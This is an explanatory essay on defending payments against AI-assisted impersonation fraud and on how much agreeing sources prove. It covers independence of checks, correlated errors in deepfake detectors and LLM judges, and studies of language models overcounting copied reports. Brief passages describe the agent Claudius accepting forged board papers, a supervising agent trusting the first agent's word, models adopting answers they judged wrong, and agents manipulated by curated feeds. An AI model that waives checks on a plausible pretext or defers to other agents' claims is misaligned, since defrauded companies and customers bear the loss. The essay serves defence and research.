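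ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026) describes an indictment alleging that a fraud scheme ran from July 2024 to February 2026 and cost companies more than $129 million. The fraudsters allegedly used AI to imitate the chief executive's voice or image and asked employees for help with a confidential transaction. The fake executive then sent the employee to lawyers at a large international firm, whom the fraudsters also impersonated. The named losses range from $2.7 million at a bank in Rhode Island to $11.6 million at a British financial technology company.

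The person asking for the money had chosen those lawyers, so contacting them would not have been an independent check, though it might have felt like one to an employee. To check the story independently, she would have had to find the law firm in her company's own records and ask its switchboard for the lawyer.

Edelson (2026), in *Fake CEOs, stolen millions*, adds that the fraudsters sometimes made contact through electronic signature platforms such as DocuSign. A message that really comes from such a platform shows only that somebody used the service to send it, so the sender may not be the chief executive. Edelson also describes an attempted fraud on a New York investment firm in October 2024, in which the operations department stopped a $2.85 million transfer that an employee had already authorised. The second check inside the company worked in this case, but a single case can't show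 how often such checks work.

### Which lessons carry over to agents

Both frauds deceived people, so neither case shows how often the same story would deceive an agent. But an agent would make the same mistake as the employees if it accepted a lawyer's call as confirmation when the requester had arranged that call.

Software could avoid some of the mistakes people make. Molesini received the message from an unfamiliar number and carried on. A program can compare the sender's number with the one on file and hold the payment if they differ, however friendly the message is. An employee may also hesitate to make a chief executive prove who he is, but a program can dial the number on file whatever the caller's rank.

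Those advantages disappear if the model can waive the check. The vending-machine agent Claudius accepted forged board papers, and if a model could skip a call-back for a good enough reason, fraudsters would probably invent one. The company can rule out secrecy as a reason in advance, because calling the real chief executive reveals nothing to him about a deal he is supposed to be running.

A supervising agent adds little if it relies on what the first agent tells it, as Claudius's supervisor did. It needs access to a record that the first agent can't edit, and it should look up the contact details in that record itself.

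### Delay, lockouts and recovery

Every method here also slows down honest people. If a company changes 200 suppliers' bank details a year and each call takes 15 minutes, the calls take 50 hours. The delays may be a bigger problem than the time spent on calls. A supplier that closes for the weekend can't confirm a change until Monday, and one that badly needs the money may stop delivering while it waits.

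Records also go out of date. If a tenth of the numbers on file no longer work, 80 of 800 genuine requests will fail the call-back. The rule forbids asking the requester for a new number, even though that would be the easiest way to help those suppliers. The agent should instead try another record already on file, such as a different contact in the contract. If that fails too, it should pass the case to an employee who can arrange a visit or write to the supplier's registered address.

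Passkeys create a similar problem when customers lose their phones. The bank needs a way to let them back in, and a fraudster can claim to have lost a phone too. Suppose fraudsters get past the passkey in 0.1% of attempts, but get through a recovery line that accepts a voice and a date of birth in 20% of attempts. They will phone the recovery line, so in practice the account is only as safe as that line. The simulated help desk that Li and colleagues attacked was this kind of recovery route.

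A bank can make account recovery more secure by asking customers to register a second passkey on a device they keep at home. If a customer has lost both passkeys, the bank can require a branch visit or a waiting period, and notify every phone number and email address it had on file before the request. It can also restore access in stages, so that the customer can see the balance and block cards immediately but can't pay anyone new for several days. A fraudster who gets through then has less to gain, and the real customer has time to object. The delay also affects honest customers, such as someone who has lost a phone and needs to pay rent to a new landlord.

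## How much agreement between sources proves

A company can run several checks instead of relying on one. Before sending the $50,000, the payment agent might phone the supplier's office, email its finance director and look up the new account number in the supplier's online portal. The extra checks add less protection if a fraudster who gets past one is likely to get past the others too.

### Three independent checks

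Suppose each check is as good as the one in the first example of Bayes' rule, which confirmed every genuine request and 5% of fakes, a likelihood ratio of 20. If the checks are independent, a fake that passes one is no more likely than any other fake to pass the next. Of 8,000 fakes, 400 would pass the phone call, 20 of those would pass the email, and one of those would also pass the portal. A genuine request is therefore 8,000 (20 × 20 × 20) times as likely as a fake to receive all three confirmations. The odds that the request is genuine rise from 4:1 to 32,000:1.

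In general, the likelihood ratios of independent checks multiply:

odds after the evidence = odds before × ratio 1 × ratio 2 × ratio 3

The checks have to be independent of each other among fake requests, and also among genuine ones. Across all requests, good checks should agree often, because they all respond to whether a request is genuine.

Some writers add logarithms instead of multiplying ratios. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probability in forensic work, calls the logarithm a weight of evidence. In one example, two witnesses each add a weight of 0.58 in favour of a hypothesis and a third adds 0.67 against it. The net weight is 0.49 in favour, and 10 to the power of 0.49 is about 3, so even odds become about 3:1.

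### One attacker behind every check

A criminal who has broken into the supplier's systems might be able to answer the email, edit the portal and redirect the office phones. Let c be the probability that the attacker controls all three checks when a request is fake. Checks under the attacker's control always confirm. Otherwise, the fake has to get past each one separately:

probability that all three confirm a fake = c + (1 − c) × 0.05³

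If c is 1%, all three checks confirm about 1.01% of fakes, and the odds that a confirmed request is genuine are about 395:1. If c is 5%, they confirm about 5.01% of fakes, and the odds fall to about 80:1, which a single check without this weakness would also give.

| Confirmations | c = 0 | c = 1% | c = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80:1 | 67:1 | 41:1 |
| 2 | 1,600:1 | 321:1 | 76:1 |
| 3 | 32,000:1 | 395:1 | 80:1 |
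| 4 | 640,000:1 | 400:1 | 80:1 |
| Any number | No limit | At most 400:1 | At most 80:1 |

The ceiling is the starting odds divided by c, and more checks of the same kind can't raise it. Making each check more accurate can't raise it either, because the attacker can succeed even when no check makes a mistake.

A check the attacker doesn't control does raise the ceiling. Suppose the company also asks the supplier's bank who owns the account, and the bank confirms 5% of fakes whether or not the attacker controls the supplier's systems. With c at 5%, the bank's confirmation raises the odds from 80:1 to about 1,600:1.

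Companies rarely know c, but multiplying the three ratios assumes that it is tiny. Even to reach 16,000:1, half the figure for independent checks, c would have to be no more than about one in 8,000, and few companies have seen enough fraud to know whether it is that low.

The same reasoning applies when two employees must approve a payment. If each wrongly approves 5% of fakes and they look at separate evidence, they both approve 0.25% of fakes, and the odds that an approved request is genuine are 1,600:1. If the second employee always relies on an email forwarded by the first, they both approve 5% of fakes and the odds are only 80:1. If the second employee relies on the forwarded email half the time, they both approve 0.05 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05), or 2.6%, and the odds are about 152:1.

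### Agreement that is too good to be true

More agreement should sometimes lower confidence. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) considers police line-ups in which every witness picks the suspect. It uses rates from earlier experiments, in which witnesses identified a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. It then assumes that one line-up in 100 is biased, so that witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time whether or not he is guilty.

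If a suspect is initially as likely to be guilty as innocent, the probability of guilt peaks at about 94% when three witnesses all identify the suspect and falls to about 59% when ten do. Witnesses at a fair line-up often fail to identify a guilty suspect, which makes ten identifications in a row very unlikely, so a biased line-up becomes the more likely explanation. Gunn and colleagues see the same logic in an ancient Jewish rule that required a court to acquit a defendant whom every judge had found guilty.

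The same thing happens in the payment example if the checks sometimes fail for honest suppliers. Suppose each check confirms only 90% of genuine requests, and c is 1%. Three confirmations out of three give odds of about 288:1, but ten out of ten give only about 139:1, which is still far better than the original 4:1. The odds fall because a genuine supplier would have about a 65% chance of failing at least one of ten checks, perhaps through a missed call, while an attacker who controlled everything would pass them all.

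### Checks that are independent only in pairs

A company that tests its checks two at a time and finds no connection still can't conclude that it can multiply all the ratios. Suppose you toss two fair coins and write 1 for heads and 0 for tails. You then write a third number, 1 if the coins match and 0 if they don't.

Each of the three numbers is 1 half the time. Any two of them are both 1 a quarter of the time, as independence requires. But all three are 1 whenever both coins land heads, which also happens a quarter of the time. If the three were jointly independent, all three would be 1 only an eighth of the time.

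The difference can be much larger for rare errors. Suppose three checks each wrongly confirm 5% of fakes, and each pair of checks both confirm 0.25%, so every pair looks independent. The third check could still confirm every fake that the first two both confirm, in which case it would add nothing to their agreement. All three would then confirm 0.25% of fakes, instead of the 0.0125% expected if all three were independent, and the odds after three confirmations would be 1,600:1 instead of 32,000:1.

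The company therefore has to count how often fakes get past all the checks. That takes a lot of testing, because if the checks were independent, only about one fake in 8,000 would get past them all.

### What two identical reports can mean

Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, proves that an agent can't, in general, detect dependence between its sources by comparing what they say. In computer security, a Sybil attack is when a single participant creates many identities. Bara defines an epistemic Sybil as a report that adds no information to the reports the agent already has, regardless of who sends it or how they word it.

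Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and two reports, each of them right 70% of the time, both call it true. If the second report is a copy of the first, it adds nothing, and the probability that the claim is true is 0.70. If the reports are independent, both are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both are wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The probability that the claim is true is then:

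0.49 ÷ (0.49 + 0.09) = 0.845

The agent sees the same two reports either way, so a rule that uses only their content must give the same answer in both cases. Whatever that answer is, in one of the cases it will be off by at least 0.072, half the distance between 0.70 and 0.845.

Similar wording can still be a useful clue, as Bara accepts. A shared spelling mistake suggests copying. But two honest employees who separately look up an account number should give the same answer, and a fraudster can use a language model to write the same lie in five different styles.

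Provenance is a better guide than agreement because it can show that two reports came from the same place, but it can't prove that they are independent. Two reports with separate recorded origins may both depend on something nobody recorded. People can also lie about where they got their information, and an agent that gives extra weight to independent sources gives them a reason to lie.

### Several readings of one source

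A shared root is one source from which several apparently separate reports derive. Reports with a shared root can still add information to one another. If several people examine the same photograph, each may notice something the others missed.

Suppose an insurer asks assessors to estimate flood damage from one photograph. The photograph itself is misleading, perhaps because it doesn't show the far wall, and this adds an error with a standard deviation of $3,000. Each assessor adds a separate error with a standard deviation of $4,000. Averaging the estimates reduces the assessors' own errors, but every estimate contains the photograph's error in full. For m assessors, the variance of the average is:

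3,000² + 4,000² ÷ m

The table compares this with a case in which every assessor has a different photograph with its own independent error.

| Assessors | Typical error, one photograph | Typical error, separate photographs | Effective number with one photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5,000 | $5,000 | 1 |
| 4 | $3,600 | $2,500 | 1.9 |
| 16 | $3,200 | $1,250 | 2.5 |
| No limit | $3,000 | Approaches zero | 2.8 |

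The last column is the effective number of sources, which is how many independent sources would carry as much information as the dependent ones at hand. To calculate it, let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two estimates. Here the photograph accounts for 9 million of each estimate's total variance of 25 million, so ρ is 0.36. If each estimate has variance v, the average of m estimates has a variance of v × (1 + ρ(m − 1)) ÷ m. The average of n independent estimates has a variance of v ÷ n. Setting the two equal gives:

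effective number = m ÷ (1 + ρ(m − 1))

As m grows, this approaches 1 ÷ ρ. Bara shows that the formula is exact when the errors follow a bell curve and every pair has the same correlation.

Hiring the same assessor 16 times would be worse, because that person would tend to repeat the same mistakes. An AI model that reads one photograph 16 times has the same problem. If repeated mistakes account for half the variance of its errors, more readings can't bring the typical error below about $4,100. Bara's tests with a language model suggest that such repetition can be substantial.

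Wu (2026), in *Split the Labor*, had already used the same discount for sources with a common origin. Wu suggests letting a language model interpret each source but using fixed arithmetic to combine the results, and warns against comparing the number of votes with a fixed threshold, because the threshold's meaning changes with the number of sources. For example, if an agent runs three independent checks that each confirm 5% of fakes, the chance that all three confirm a fake is 0.0125%. If it runs ten and accepts an item once any three confirm it, the chance of accepting a fake is about 1.15%, 92 times as high.

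### When the formula misleads

The formula for the effective number needs a value for ρ. *SCAFFOLD* (Cho and Gupta, 2026), a proposal for deciding when old test results still justify letting an agent act, cautions that the formula doesn't directly apply when the correlation between evaluators' errors is unknown.

The effective number of checks can also mislead when ρ is known, because it describes the error of an average, not the chance that every check fails at once. In the payment example with c at 5%, wrong confirmations have a correlation of about 0.49, so three checks count as about 1.5 independent ones. Someone who raised one check's likelihood ratio to the power of 1.5 would put the odds at nearly 140:1. With ten checks, the same method would give about 300:1. The correct figure is 80:1 in both cases. An agent deciding whether to send money should therefore estimate c directly, even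 if only roughly.

### What philosophers have found about agreeing witnesses

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet published a theorem about juries that decide by majority vote. If the jurors vote independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a large enough jury will almost certainly reach the right verdict.

Franz Dietrich and Christian List's *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (2004) explains why this guarantee can fail. Jurors in a trial all hear the same evidence, and sometimes that evidence is misleading. If this happens in 5% of trials, a jury of perfect reasoners will be wrong 5% of the time, however large the jury is. This is the same kind of ceiling as c. Dietrich and List assume we know that the jurors share their evidence. Bara adds that an agent generally can't tell from the verdicts that they do.

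Erik Olsson's *Corroborating Testimony, Probability and Surprise* (2002) examines when agreement is surprising. Suppose two employees each misremember an account number 10% of the time, and their mistakes are spread evenly over 1,000 possible numbers. They would both give the same wrong number only once in 100,000 cases (0.1 × 0.1 ÷ 1,000), so a match is very strong evidence. If both copied the number from one forged email, a match wouldn't be surprising.

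Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann's *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (2002) complicates the advice to seek varied sources by showing that two results from one instrument can sometimes be stronger evidence than one result from each of two instruments. For example, suppose one instrument in ten always gives the right answer and the others answer at random, saying "yes" 30% of the time. Two yeses from the same instrument are about 2.2 times as likely if the right answer is yes as if it is no. One yes from each of two instruments is only about 1.9 times as likely. The repeated yes is stronger evidence because it makes it more likely that the instrument is one of the reliable ones, whose answers are always right.

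That exception is of little use to a payment agent because it depends on a bad source answering at random. A fraudster on the phone will give the same answer every time, so asking him twice provides no more evidence than asking once.

### Shared roots in recordings and documents

| What the agent has | Possible shared root | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| The same clip from ten accounts | One original upload | A separate recording by another witness |
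| An email, an invoice and a chat message from a supplier | One hijacked account | A call to the number on file |
| Videos of a flooded room from three angles | One AI generator | A visit to the building |
| Passes from three detectors | The same training data | Confirmation from someone who was there |

Reposts add little evidence that a clip is genuine, though a local resident who reposts it might have recognised the street. The agent would learn more by asking her what she recognised than by counting her post as another source.

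One hijacked mailbox can compromise several channels, because many services send password resets by email. An intruder who can read a supplier's email may also be able to log in to its chat account and invoice portal.

Comparing several camera angles is a good way to detect a forgery when only one picture has been altered, because the others would not match it. It is less effective against software that can keep a whole invented scene consistent across angles.

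The agent can also introduce a common source of error. Cho and Gupta describe a model that writes a piece of software, infers what the software should do, invents the tests and judges the results. All the favourable results may rest on one misunderstanding. A payment agent would have a similar weakness if one model transcribed the call, summarised the email and judged whether they agreed.

### Detectors that miss the same fakes

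Different detectors can miss the same fakes. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 systems, including ten specialised image detectors, on 638 genuine photographs and 600 AI-generated or edited images that had circulated online, many of them in support of false claims. For 37% of the fakes, at least three quarters of the systems failed to flag the image.

All ten specialised detectors missed the same 94 fakes. The published detection rates imply that all ten would have missed only about 23 if their errors had been independent. Passing all ten is therefore weak evidence that a picture is genuine. One detector alone flagged 26% of genuine photographs, so at most 74% could have passed all ten. Since 16% of fakes did, a genuine photograph was at most 4.7 times as likely as a fake to pass all ten.

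*Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (Ali, 2026) found much weaker dependence. Three open-source detectors all missed the same 86 of 2,000 pictures from GPT-Image-2, against about 58 expected if their errors had been independent. When all three detectors judge a picture genuine, multiplying their likelihood ratios gives about 27 in favour of its being genuine, but the actual counts give about 18, so the combined evidence was about a third weaker than it would have been with independent detectors. However, all the fakes came from one generator and the genuine photographs were at least 12 years old, so the test may have been unusually easy.

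Agreement was especially useful when detectors flagged a photograph as fake. Accepting a flag from any one of Ali's detectors caused false alarms on 20.7% of the genuine photographs. Requiring flags from at least two cut that to 1.7%, but it also cut the share of fakes caught from 95.7% to 69.5%. Ali didn't test whether a stricter threshold on a single detector would do as well.

General-purpose models tend more strongly to be right and wrong about the same images. *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) tested four of them on photographs like those people submit in disputes, such as pictures of damaged goods, and on AI-generated versions. Whether one model judged an image correctly correlated with whether another did at 0.66 to 0.84, so the four were worth only 1.1 to 1.3 independent models. Between people and models, the correlations were only 0.26 to 0.34. Adding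 a person therefore brings more independent judgement than adding another model, though that judgement may still be poor. On images from the hardest generator, people caught 48.5% of the fakes and the models caught 5.9% on average.

Speech detectors can share a weakness even when they rely on different cues. *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?* (2026) found that three detectors used different cues, but combining them gave only a modest gain, probably because heavy compression impaired all three. Compression on a phone line could therefore weaken all of them at once.

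Voting can also let weaker systems outvote a stronger one. In one track of the audio competition *AT-ADD* (2026), the best system scored 90.7%. A majority vote scored 89.9% with the top three systems and 88.9% with the top five, even though the leading systems often made different mistakes.

Checks that err independently on genuine material can still make correlated errors on fakes. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) found no correlation between its detectors' errors on text written by people, but their misses on AI text were correlated. Of two detectors from the same developer, the newer one missed 36% of the AI texts that the older one had missed, but only 4% of those the older one had caught. After a pass from the older detector, a pass from the newer one therefore has a likelihood ratio of at most 2.8 in favor of human authorship. The researchers did not count the newer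 detector's pass as separate evidence.

Combining detectors can be more useful when they were trained on different data. *The Alpha Blending Hypothesis* (2026) describes two face detectors that were trained on different datasets and looked for different cues. Alone, they had AUCs of 91.3% and 90%. Averaging their outputs raised the AUC to 94%.

### Panels of AI judges

An agent might ask several language models whether a request looks genuine. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) suggests that their agreement would be weaker evidence than the number of models implies. In that study, nine models from seven families answered 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The panel was equivalent to about 2.18 independent votes, and adding more models of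 the same kind could never raise that number above about 2.6. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time.

Newer and more accurate models aren't necessarily more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent models would. Although they came from different companies, the three were equivalent to 1.41 independent judges.

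Adding five weaker open models to a panel of six leading ones raised its effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. A company that chose its judges only for their independence could make worse decisions.

### An older lesson from software

Separately built systems can fail together. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and a computer takes a majority vote of the results. The method works best if the versions fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in a 1980s experiment and found that it didn't hold. Programmers who work separately can still make mistakes on the same difficult cases.

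Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Fusion Under Component Failure*, connect that research with a fault in their own image detector. Their system combined five scores, but three came from versions of one model that prepared images the same way. When the researchers submitted a single-pixel image, those three versions and one other detector failed to produce a score. The only working detector gave a 2% chance that the image was AI-generated, but the combined system gave 99.85% because its developers had never trained it to handle missing scores.

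A rule outside the model prevented this error by making the system withhold its verdict unless detectors with at least two different architectures had produced scores. A payment agent could use a similar rule and count a confirmation only if it comes from a different organisation or a different record. Such rules can't guarantee that sources are independent, because two detectors with different architectures may have been trained on the same pictures, and two companies may have copied an account number from the same forged email.

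## How language models count copied sources

A payment agent may use a language model to judge how much several agreeing reports prove. The reports might be three summaries of one email, or one news story on three websites. Researchers have tested whether models count such reports as one source or as several, and whether software can remove the copies first.

### Thirty-two readings of one memo

Bara, who proved that content alone can't always reveal copying, also measured how much false confidence copying creates. In more than 20,000 calls, a small model of Anthropic's Haiku class read short memos about invented companies. Each memo gave sales for one part of the business directly, for a second part as a percentage of the first, and for a third as growth over the previous quarter. The model had to estimate total revenue from these figures. The figures were slightly wrong, so even a perfect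 reading would have missed the true revenue.

A fixed formula, not the model, then pooled the estimates and calculated a range that should have contained the true revenue 95% of the time. When the formula treated the reports as independent, the range contained the true revenue for 94.0% of the companies when it was based on one report, but for only 26.3% when it was based on 32 reports on the same memo.

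The range had become far too narrow. It was calculated as if the 32 estimates were independent, in which case averaging them would have cut the typical error by more than 80%. The error actually fell by only about 10%, because most of it was the same in every report.

Bara then kept the number of reports at 16 and varied the number of memos they came from. When all 16 reports came from one memo, the range contained the truth 40.0% of the time. When each report came from a separate memo with an independent error, it did so 92.7% of the time, the same as for a formula that took the sources into account. The shared memo therefore caused the fault, rather than the number of reports.

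The paper's figures also allow a calculation that Bara doesn't report, of how many independent reports the 32 were worth. The memos' own errors had a variance of about 2,519, and the model's reading errors had a variance of about 5,108. When the model read one memo repeatedly, its reading errors had a correlation of 0.719. The correlation between the total errors of two reports was therefore:

(2,519 + 0.719 × 5,108) ÷ (2,519 + 5,108) = 0.81

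With that correlation, 32 reports are worth about 1.2 independent ones under the formula for the effective number of sources, and more reports would add almost nothing.

The experiment used one small model and one kind of memo, so the 1.2 figure doesn't apply to other tasks. Even a model that never misread a memo would have the same problem, because it would give the same estimate 32 times, and those 32 reports would be exactly as informative as one.

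### Three reprints of one story

Bara's experiment used a formula to count sources. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested models that had to count them themselves. The main test used 80 false claims about invented people, such as where someone was born. Four models read reports of each claim from invented news outlets and answered "true" or "false".

Since the people didn't exist, the models had almost no evidence except the reports. Without reports, they accepted at most 1% of the claims. With reports, they accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones. The table shows the share of false claims that each model accepted.

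| What the model read | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three identical reports from three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three identical reports from one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Ten identical reports | 44% | 50% | 100% | 85% |
| Three reports in different wordings | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three identical reports, with a note that they share one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |
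| Three identical reports, with a table of their original sources | 42% | 88% | 49% | 1% |

Llama 3.2 and phi4, which are small enough to run on a company's own computers, counted reprints as confirmation. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted nearly everything after one report, so repetition could raise its acceptance rate only slightly. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate rose from 64% to 76%, an increase small enough to be chance. None of the four is among the newest models.

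The names of the outlets, which a fraudster can invent for free, mattered as much as the repetition. Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims when all three copies were attributed to one outlet, but 71% when each was attributed to a different outlet.

More copies weren't always more persuasive. Both small models accepted fewer claims after ten identical reports than after three, although some of phi4's answers to ten reports ran past the length limit and counted as rejections. When the three identical reports carried the names of Reuters, AP and the BBC, acceptance fell from 90% to 55% for phi4 and from 76% to 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The matching text may have looked suspicious because rival news outlets rarely publish exactly the same words.

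### Telling the model where the reports came from

Warning that the reports shared one source had no clear effect on Llama 3.2 or phi4. The warning stopped Gemini 2.5 Pro from accepting any of the reprinted claims, but the model then also rejected every true claim about an invented person.

Three reports known to be copies should be about as convincing as one report, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had accepted 64% of claims after a single report. The warning therefore had too strong an effect, perhaps partly because the model had to answer "true" or "false". When Metales and colleagues let it answer "unsure", it did so for every claim that came with the warning, which is a sensible response to one unconfirmed story.

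Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted every claim that it read in three different wordings, but only 36% of claims when a note said the three versions were rewrites of one story. Someone could therefore get a true claim rejected by attaching a false note of this kind to genuine reports.

Newer models can do much better if the prompt tells them exactly how the sources depend on each other. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave models yes-or-no puzzles in which two sources each issued three reports. Each report had a 65% chance of being right. The prompt also stated how strongly reports from the same source were linked, from not at all to perfect copying, so Bayes' rule gave an exact answer to each puzzle.

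Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within 0.1 percentage points of that answer in all but three of 5,952 cases. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, gave repeated reports too much weight. Three perfect copies of a report that is right 65% of the time should move even odds to about 1.9:1. Haiku 5.5's average weighting implies odds of about 6:1, almost what three independent reports would justify.

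Shao and colleagues then told the models to use only the earliest report from each source. When the reports were perfect copies, this instruction cut Haiku 5.5's typical error from about 18 percentage points to 3. When the reports were independent, following the instruction meant discarding four useful reports out of six. Haiku 5.5's error rose from about 12 points to 21, and the errors of Opus 5.5 and Sol rose from almost zero to 21. These errors are square roots of the paper's mean squared errors.

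A company should therefore test such an instruction on the model it uses, with both copied and independent reports. It also shouldn't expect the near-perfect results, because a payment agent rarely knows how strongly two sources depend on each other. A follow-up test described that dependence only in words, which didn't give the models enough information to find the exact answer every time. Opus 5.5 matched it in 319 of 998 puzzles and Sol in 435.

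### When repetition lowers confidence

Repetition doesn't always make a model more confident. *GraphEcho* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied models that read networks of linked notes about fictional research findings. Several routes through a network could lead to the same study, so a model could come across one finding many times.

| Model | One route to one study | Five routes to one study | Five routes to five studies |
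|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Qwen3-4B | 88% | 95% | 95% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85% | 83% | 89% |
| GPT-5-mini | 76% | 72% | 80% |

Each percentage is the probability a model gave that the claim was true. Qwen3-4B responded to five routes to one study almost as it did to five separate studies. Qwen3-8B and GPT-5-mini distinguished the two cases, becoming slightly less confident when the extra routes led to the same study and more confident when they led to new studies.

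The effect on searching was more consistent. Wang and colleagues let each model choose up to six moves through a network in which one study supported a claim and another opposed it. When the researchers added four more routes to the supporting study, the share of moves spent on evidence already seen rose for all four models, by 6 to 39 percentage points. The accuracy of their verdicts rose by 30 points for Qwen3-8B and fell by 62 for GPT-5-mini. A payment agent with a limited number of checks could likewise waste them on an email, an attachment and a chat message that all repeat one claim.

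Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, also found that repeated messages had less effect together than the sum of their separate effects. That result is compatible with overcounting, because an exact copy should have no additional effect, not just a smaller one.

Their larger finding is that models can recognise an answer as wrong and still adopt it, which is a reason not to rely on a model's own comments about its sources. Over more than ten million trials with 12 models, they tested separately whether a model could recognise a wrong answer and whether it would adopt that answer when a tool or another agent proposed it. In logic puzzles, models adopted 93% to 100% of the answers they had correctly judged to be wrong. The experiment did not test copied sources, but a payment agent might similarly recognise that two emails have one origin and still treat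 them as two confirmations.

Models also accepted an error from an outside source more readily if they were already likely to make it. Two copies of one model that check each other's work may therefore easily accept each other's mistakes.

### Agreement without copying

Agents can make the same mistake even when none of them copies another and everything they read is accurate. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) had five agents separately read the same social-media feed. The posts were truthful, but the researchers had selected and arranged them to suggest a rumour that no single post established.

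On average, individual agents accepted the rumour 74% of the time when they used proprietary models and 70% when they used openly available ones. The five agents did little better by majority vote, accepting 60% to 75% of rumours, depending on the group of models. Another model then reviewed the feed together with the agents' reports and accepted 58% to 70%.

A payment agent could make this mistake even with genuine documents. If a supplier really has moved its office and appointed a new finance director, a change of bank might seem natural, but neither fact shows that the supplier has a new account. Asking four more agents to read the same announcements wouldn't add any evidence of one.

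Hu and colleagues had more success with a program that checked whether any single post directly supported the claim and passed the result to the agent. This raised the accuracy of the agents' decisions by 6 to 29 percentage points. Because the program checks for direct support, it doesn't need to identify who copied whom. However, it can wrongly flag a claim as unsupported when the claim follows only from several posts taken together.

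### Removing copies before the model reads them

A company can also use ordinary software to group the copies and show the model only the earliest report from each group. Metales and colleagues call such a group a chain. Their text-matching program splits each article into overlapping runs of five words and links two articles if at least 60% of the distinct runs in the pair appear in both.

In a sample of 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019, the program linked 18.9% to a near-copy at another outlet. Most of the links the researchers examined came from news agencies, shared ownership or licensed content, so copying is a normal part of publishing, not a sign of fraud.

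Text matching caught 92% of reprints with light edits, such as a missing first line, but none of 600 rewrites by three language models. Changing every fifth word is enough to leave no five-word run intact, and a language model changes far more than that when it rewrites a text.

Comparing meanings instead of words didn't solve the problem in Bara's experiment. Bara replaced the reports' explanations with new ones in either similar or varied wording, but kept their revenue estimates. A program then grouped reports whose explanations had similar meanings. It found 1.4 more groups on average when the wording varied, but only 0.04 more when the number of memos rose from one to four. At every threshold, the program either merged at least about 85% of the pairs it should have separated or separated at least about 85% of the pairs it should have merged. The wording was deliberately misleading, so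 ordinary reports might be easier to sort.

A more effective test is to check for new details. Metales and colleagues extracted the names, numbers and quotations from each article, and treated a later report as a copy if fewer than 40% of its details were new. The test caught 91% of plain rewrites by phi4 and wrongly flagged only 1 of 100 pairs of independent reports. When phi4 added invented details to its rewrites, the test caught 74% of them. It also missed 83% of articles in which human reporters had reworked material from a shared source, because reporters usually add details of their own.

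The researchers then inserted true and false claims into real news articles and ran both programs on them. The table shows the share of claims that two models accepted when they saw every report and when they saw one report per chain.

| Claims | phi4, every report | phi4, one per chain | Llama 3.2, every report | Llama 3.2, one per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, in reprints | 57% | 9% | 56% | 7% |
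| False, in rewrites | 67% | 14% | 62% | 9% |
| False, in rewrites with invented details | 67% | 34% | 62% | 25% |
| False, from two colluding sources | 62% | 61% | 30% | 30% |
| True | 51% | 49% | 34% | 24% |

The result for reprints is partly circular, because the text-matching program originally identified those groups of reprints. The results for rewrites don't have that problem.

Removing copies lowered the share of true claims that phi4 accepted by only 2.4 percentage points. For Llama 3.2, the share fell by 10 points, a loss of about three in ten of the true claims it would otherwise have accepted. Repetition had made Llama 3.2 more likely to accept both true and false claims, so removing the copies made it reject more of both.

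An attacker can respond by sending more copies. If the program catches each copy 92% of the time and its misses are independent, the chance that at least one of ten gets through is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%. The model then receives at least two reports that look separate. In practice, the misses may cluster. When phi4 rewrote each of 20 articles ten times, the details test missed at least one copy for 15% of the articles. If the misses had been independent at the same overall rate, it would have missed at least one copy for 46%.

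### Why collusion gets through

Removing copies had almost no effect on claims from colluding sources, because these sources agree on a lie and then write separate accounts of it instead of copying each other. The fake chief executive and the fake lawyer in the Fideuram fraud supported each other in this way. Their messages served different purposes and used different wording, so a program that looked for copied text would have found nothing to link them.

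Requiring two chains doesn't help either. On the real news articles, a rule that accepted any claim with two apparently separate chains, without using a model, let through 99% of the colluding lies. It also rejected half of the true claims, because only one outlet had reported them. Many honest payment requests also have only one source, the supplier.

Metales and colleagues suggest looking beyond the text to who owns each outlet, when it published and which agency it credits. The equivalent for a payment request is to find out who controls the mailbox, the phone number and the account.

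### Merging and discounting reports with a shared root

An agent that knows several reports come from the same source can merge them or give the group less weight. Wang and colleagues compared merging with milder fixes, such as labeling the sources or telling the agent to count distinct ones, using an agent based on Qwen3-4B. When the agent could see the sources but had no identifying labels, it was right about the fictional claims 43% of the time. Neither of the milder fixes improved on that, but merging the reports that traced back to the same study raised accuracy to 83%.

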